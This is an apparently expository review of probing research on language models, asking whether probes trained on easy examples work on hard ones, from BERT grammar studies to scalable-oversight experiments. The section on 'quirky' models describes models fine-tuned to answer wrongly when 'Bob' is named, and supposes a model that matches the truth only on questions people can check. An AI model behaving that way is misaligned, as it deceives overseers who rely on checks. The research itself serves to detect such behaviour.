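If a probe trained on easy examples did match the baseline, and both scored well, that would be good evidence that the probe had found a feature that works beyond its training examples. The feature might still be superficial, such as a neighbouring "to". Even if it were grammatical, the result would not show that BERT uses it to predict words.

Kunz discusses two studies from 2021 that are relevant to this last point. Ravichander and colleagues showed that a network can encode linguistic properties irrelevant to the task it was trained on. Elazar and colleagues removed the information that a linear probe uses for a given task and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Removing low-level syntactic information did the most damage. Removing information about named entities did little damage, and removing information for detecting phrases did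 none, even though probes learn these tasks easily.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* offers a newer way to look for signs that a model uses the information a probe finds. The researchers study two Pythia language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. For each property, they take the directions in the model's vectors that a linear probe relies on and measure how much of the model's prediction error is sensitive to small changes along those directions. They compare this with the same measurement for the directions used by a probe trained on a control task.

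In the larger model, the difference for parts of speech and dependency labels peaked early in training and then declined, but it stayed positive. This suggests that the model's predictions depend on these directions more than memorised word identity alone would explain. The evidence is weaker than what removing the information would provide, because it concerns only very small changes. If a probe had passed an extrapolation test, either method could help show whether the model uses the feature that the probe found.

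### Evidence from newer models

All the accuracies from the extrapolation splits date from 2021 and come from one English model, BERT, released in 2018. Nobody appears to have repeated the splits on a newer language model. The Pythia study uses the same English corpus and the same two tasks, but it relies on control tasks and doesn't separate easy examples from hard ones.

The closest evidence on arc length comes from *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025), which used structural probes to look for a sentence's whole grammatical tree in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and a larger version of BERT. A structural probe learns to transform the word vectors so that the distance between two words matches the number of links between them in the tree. The researchers then connect the words into a tree with the smallest total distance and check which of the true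 links appear in it.

The probes found fewer of the true links as the words moved further apart. They also tended to link words just because the words were close together. Diego-Simón and colleagues confirmed the effect with artificial sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where adverbs separate the subject from its verb. A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 points. Accuracy depended little on how predictable the words were.

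These probes had trained on arcs of every length, so the results resemble the hard-test baseline more than an extrapolation score. The task is also harder than dependency labelling, where the probe gets the correct pair of words and only has to name the relation. Long arcs evidently remain difficult for probes on models much larger than the original BERT, but we can't tell from these results how well a probe trained only on short arcs would do.

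The study does show that a probe's design can affect its results. A second type, the polar probe, also learns the direction and type of each link, and its accuracy fell more slowly with distance. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the extra grammatical information makes the polar probe rely less on surface cues. If so, the probe's design may explain some of the failure on long arcs in 2021.

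*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports a related tagging test on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. The training and test sets contained different words, so the probe could not look up a test word's usual tag. It still reached around 90% accuracy, which is good evidence against a simple lookup table. But the test words, though new to the probe, were not necessarily ambiguous. A probe could do well by tagging a new word as a noun because its vector resembles those of known nouns, and still fail when a familiar noun appears as a verb, which is the failure the most-frequent-tag split tests for.

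## Do probes trained on easy cases work on hard ones in later studies?

Later researchers have trained probes on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, often with more success than Kunz and Kuhlmann had with BERT. Few of them were building on the 2021 paper. The study that most clearly continues it is Kunz and Kuhlmann's own 2022 paper, which reuses the most-frequent-tag criterion. The best-known later tests are in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024). Neither cites the extrapolation-split paper, and both start from a different problem.

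Scalable oversight is the problem of how people can supervise an AI system on questions whose answers they cannot check. People can only label questions they can answer, so their training data will be easier than the questions where they most need help. Kunz and Kuhlmann chose to train on easy examples to expose shortcuts, but in scalable oversight, easy examples may be the only ones available.

### Alice, Bob and the hardest quarter

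Mallen and colleagues asked whether a probe can recover the right answer from a model that has learned to give a wrong one. They wrote 12 datasets of two-choice questions, each with one set of correct labels and one of systematically wrong labels. They then fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each dataset. The resulting 96 "quirky" models were trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, a sum is labeled correct for Bob if its first digit is one too high.

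The measure of hardness depends on the dataset. For arithmetic, it is the size of the numbers. For facts about cities and books, it is obscurity, measured by a city's population or a book's number of reader ratings. For the three remaining datasets, it is the average loss of a family of language models, much like one of Kunz and Kuhlmann's scores. The easiest quarter of each dataset counts as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

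In the main test, a linear probe is trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. On the training questions, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so the probe could learn to predict either. With Bob in the prompt, the two answers differ, and a probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would repeat Bob's mistakes.

Mallen and colleagues measure success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They then calculate how much of the gap between a bad probe and a good one has been closed:

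share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts.

The best method, a logistic regression, reads the model's activations twice, once with each possible answer added to the question. Trained on Alice's questions and tested on Bob's, with no restriction on difficulty, it recovered 89% of the gap. With easy questions for training and hard ones for testing, it recovered 75%. The average floor in that test was 0.53 and the average ceiling 0.87, so 75% corresponds to

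0.53 + 0.75 × (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.79

The probe therefore ranked a true statement above a false one about 79% of the time, in contexts where Bob's answers were little better than guesses.

The averages hide a wide spread. In the table, the last column is calculated from the other three.

| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | Gap recovered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.69 | 0.99 | 92% | 0.97 |
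| Is a city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.53 | 0.87 | 92% | 0.84 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.65 | 0.97 | 86% | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.26 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.68 |
| Modular addition | 0.48 | 0.60 | 73% | 0.57 |
| Subtraction | 0.37 | 0.90 | 49% | 0.63 |

A probe that recovers a high share of the gap is not necessarily useful. For modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after division by 113, the probe recovered 73% of the gap but was still close to guessing, because even the ceiling was only 0.60. For capital cities and book authors, the floor and ceiling were too close together for the ratio to be meaningful, and it came out at −103% and −276%.

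The 75% figure also combines two changes, from Alice to Bob and from easy to hard. The nearest equivalent of an extrapolation split keeps Alice in the prompt and changes only the difficulty. In that comparison, Mallen and colleagues report that training probes on just the easy questions made them only slightly worse on hard ones. But this was a less severe test than the arc-length split on BERT, because the hard questions were not very hard for a probe. The average ceiling was 0.87 on hard questions and 0.89 on questions of every difficulty. Most of the hardness measures predicted the fine-tuned models' own performance only modestly, and city population did not predict it at all.

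Probes on middle layers tended to track the truth, while some on later layers followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on questions like those in training. Choosing a layer this way requires no hard or untruthful examples.

The experiment has a more serious limit as evidence about supervision. Fine-tuning taught these models the correct answers and a name that signals when to use them. A real model might instead rely on a single procedure that agrees with the truth on every question people can check and departs from it only on questions they can't. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave it to future work. A probe trained on such a model's easy answers might detect that procedure rather than the truth.

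### Training on easy questions in place of hard ones

Hase and colleagues compared three ways of preparing a model for hard questions: training it on easy ones, training it on hard ones, and not training it at all. Their measure has the same form as the one above, but with different end points:

share of gap recovered = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. The questions came from school science tests, high-school and college science and mathematics, trivia that requires several facts, and mathematical word problems. The seven measures of hardness included grade level, question length and the number of reasoning steps. These measures correlated only weakly, so a question that is hard by one is often not hard by another.

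The headline result, a recovery of 70–100%, comes from in-context learning rather than probes. Llama-2-70B saw up to ten solved examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights gave similar results on three of the four datasets and worse ones on word problems. The evidence is strong for school science but rather thin elsewhere, and some of the in-context estimates are very imprecise. Recovery was 96% ± 10 points on school science split by grade level, 97% ± 59 on college questions after high-school examples, and 72% ± 93 on trivia.

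Hase and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on Llama's frozen states. These are probes, but they predict the answer to a question rather than a property of a word. Each classifier scored the possible answers from the last token's vectors and chose the highest-scoring one. The paper's introduction includes linear classifiers in the general finding, but its comparison of methods reports high recovery across datasets only for in-context learning and fine-tuning.

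Suppose a hard example costs twice as much to label as an easy one. With the same labeling budget, linear classifiers trained on easy examples did better on hard questions more often than those trained on hard examples. On the college questions, training on easy examples also worked better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. So easy examples can be a better use of a labeling budget, but these results don't show that one easy example is as useful as one hard example.

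Kunz and Kuhlmann trained their hard-test baseline on the full mixture of examples. Hase and colleagues trained their reference only on hard examples, and used the same number as for the easy-trained classifier (160 in the main set-up), so neither had the advantage of a larger training set. Their comparison tests whether easy examples can replace hard ones, whereas Kunz and Kuhlmann's measures what a probe loses when the hard examples are missing.

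Measuring what training adds also requires subtracting the model's score without any examples. Across all the school science questions, easy and hard, Llama-2-70B answered 86% correctly without examples, and a linear classifier trained on a random sample reached 89%, so training added only three percentage points.

The benefit of easy data shrinks as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grows. With in-context learning, eighth-grade science questions recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, and third-grade questions recovered 57%. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) divides the data more finely and reaches a less optimistic conclusion. It sorts the questions of six benchmarks into ten levels using Item Response Theory, a statistical method from educational testing that infers a question's difficulty from which answers were right and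 wrong. Across several families and sizes of language model, performance fell significantly as the training and test levels moved apart, whether the training data was easier or harder than the test data. These results are for trained language models, not probes on frozen ones, but they suggest that testing on a neighbouring level can give much better results than testing on a distant one.

### Removing what a probe could memorise

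Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, returned to grammar and BERT, also without citing the extrapolation-split paper. They searched 17 commonly used probing datasets for test items that a probe could get right from memory, because the same word or phrase occurs in the training data with only one label. By their count, such items make up 90% of the tagging test set in the English Web Treebank, the corpus Kunz and Kuhlmann used, and 38% of its dependency-labelling test set.

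They trained probes on the full training data, removed the memorisable items from the test set, and compared BERT with a copy of BERT with random weights. The accuracies below are for probes with one hidden layer, and those for the full test set are calculated from the relative drops they report.

| Dataset | Test set | BERT | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, Penn Treebank | Full | 97% | 83% |
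| Tagging, Penn Treebank | Filtered | 84% | 49% |
| Dependency labelling, English Web Treebank | Full | 86% | 58% |
| Dependency labelling, English Web Treebank | Filtered | 81% | 42% |

Filtering the test set raised BERT's lead over random weights in tagging from 14 points to 35. Selectivity had already separated trained from untrained networks, but it required a second task with random labels, whereas filtering changes only the test set. Filtering did not separate them on every task. When the task was to decide whether two words are grammatically linked at all, linear probes on the filtered Penn Treebank scored 64% with BERT and 63% with random weights.

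This is a harder test, but the training data still contains difficult cases, so the filtered scores are closer to a hard-test baseline than to an extrapolation split. It is also unclear what makes the remaining items hard, since some are ambiguous words and others are words the probe never saw in training. A trained model gives a noun the probe hasn't seen a vector similar to those of other nouns, and nothing in a random network would be expected to produce that similarity. BERT's lead may therefore come as much from information about individual words as from its use of context.

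### Harder data or merely different data

Many recent studies test probes on data that differs from their training data, for example in topic or source, but isn't harder. A failure on such data shows that the probe relied on something peculiar to its training set, but it is little evidence of whether the probe can generalize from easy cases to hard ones.

Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, measured the effect of topic alone. They trained probes on arguments about some of eight topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy, and tested them on the others. Averaged over eight language models, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that here gives every label equal weight) fell by only 0.5 points for tagging and 1.2 for dependency labelling, the two grammatical tasks, but by 4.5 for recognising names and 11.0 for deciding which side an argument takes. New words affected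 tagging much more than new topics did. Even when the topics were the same in training and testing, probes scored about 16 points lower on words absent from training than they did overall.

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, April 2026) tested a larger shift in the source of the data. The study examined whether language models represent how well a learner writes in a foreign language. It used 6,049 essays from nine corpora in seven languages, graded on the European scale from A1 for beginners to C2. The researchers trained five kinds of probe on seven models and tested them twice, first on a random fifth of the essays and then on a whole corpus left out of training.

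They scored the probes by quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the human grades and penalises large errors more than small ones. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The probes' average fell from 0.587 on the random split to 0.379 on the unseen corpora, a drop of about 35%. A baseline that used only the lengths of the essay, its sentences and its words fell from 0.446 to 0.336. The probes' average lead over this baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, which is more damaging than the drop in their own score.

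The study is good evidence that a random split overstates how well these probes work, but it isn't evidence about difficulty, because nothing in its design makes the unseen essays harder. Leaving out a corpus changes the topic, the type of task and the grading method all at once, and for five of the nine corpora it also removes the only training essays in that language. The range of grades changes too. Only two of the 806 Italian essays are above B1, for example, and kappa tends to be lower when the grades are bunched together, even if the errors are no larger.

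*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, October 2026) uses "difficulty" in another sense. It studies probes that monitor conversations with a language model. Checkervarty trained them to recognise high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction, using between 10 and 590 conversations written by other models. The test data came from 14 sources, each representing a different kind of conversation. For each probe, Checkervarty estimated how many training conversations give half of the eventual improvement. The median was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for following instructions.

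One explanation would be that instruction-following is harder to learn. But when a probe trained and was tested on a single kind of conversation, it needed only about 11 examples for instructions and 7 for each of the other concepts. What differed was how well one kind prepared the probe for the others:

| Concept | AUROC on other kinds, generated conversations | AUROC on other kinds, real conversations |
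|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

A probe trained to detect unjustified refusals transfers poorly to replies that contradict a document, though both kinds of reply fail to follow the instruction. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the difference in data needs to this poor transfer for generated conversations, and 66% for real ones. "Difficulty" in the paper's title refers to the number of examples a probe needs for a given kind of conversation, and the study does not sort individual conversations into easy and hard.

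Neither 2026 study cites Kunz and Kuhlmann, but Checkervarty's result is relevant to interpreting their splits. An easy training set can leave out whole kinds of example as well as hard ones. Short arcs include few or no examples of some relations, so a probe trained on them is tested on relations it has rarely or never seen, as well as on harder examples.

### Why these results can look better than BERT's

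The truth probes had a simpler task than dependency labelling because they chose between two answers rather than dozens of relations. Both answers appeared in the easy set of every dataset except one on city populations, where the easy questions all had the same answer. Mallen and colleagues left that dataset out of the easy-to-hard results.

The easy examples were also less likely to mislead the probe. In the most-frequent-tag split, a lookup table works in training and fails in the test. Training on small numbers or famous cities doesn't favor a rule that fails on large numbers or obscure cities. The quirky-model probes could have learned to predict the model's output, but that rule fails because of the change from Alice to Bob, not the change in difficulty.

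Newer models are probably part of the explanation too. Hase and colleagues suggest that Llama-2-70B learned far more in pretraining than older models did, so a few easy examples are enough to draw that knowledge out. They contrast their results with those of Swayamdipta and colleagues, who found in 2020 that BERT did worse at commonsense reasoning after fine-tuning on easy data than on hard data. In the quirky models, the share of the gap recovered rose with the capability of the original model. Mallen and colleagues and Hase and colleagues also used linear probes, which have less capacity to memorise than the hidden-layer probe in the BERT experiments.

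The contrast is partly due to how the results are expressed. If zero is the floor and the best baseline of 85% is the ceiling, the best arc-length scores of 46% and 62% recover 54% and 73% of the gap. The second share is close to the 75% that Mallen and colleagues report, but a floor above zero would be more realistic and would lower both shares.
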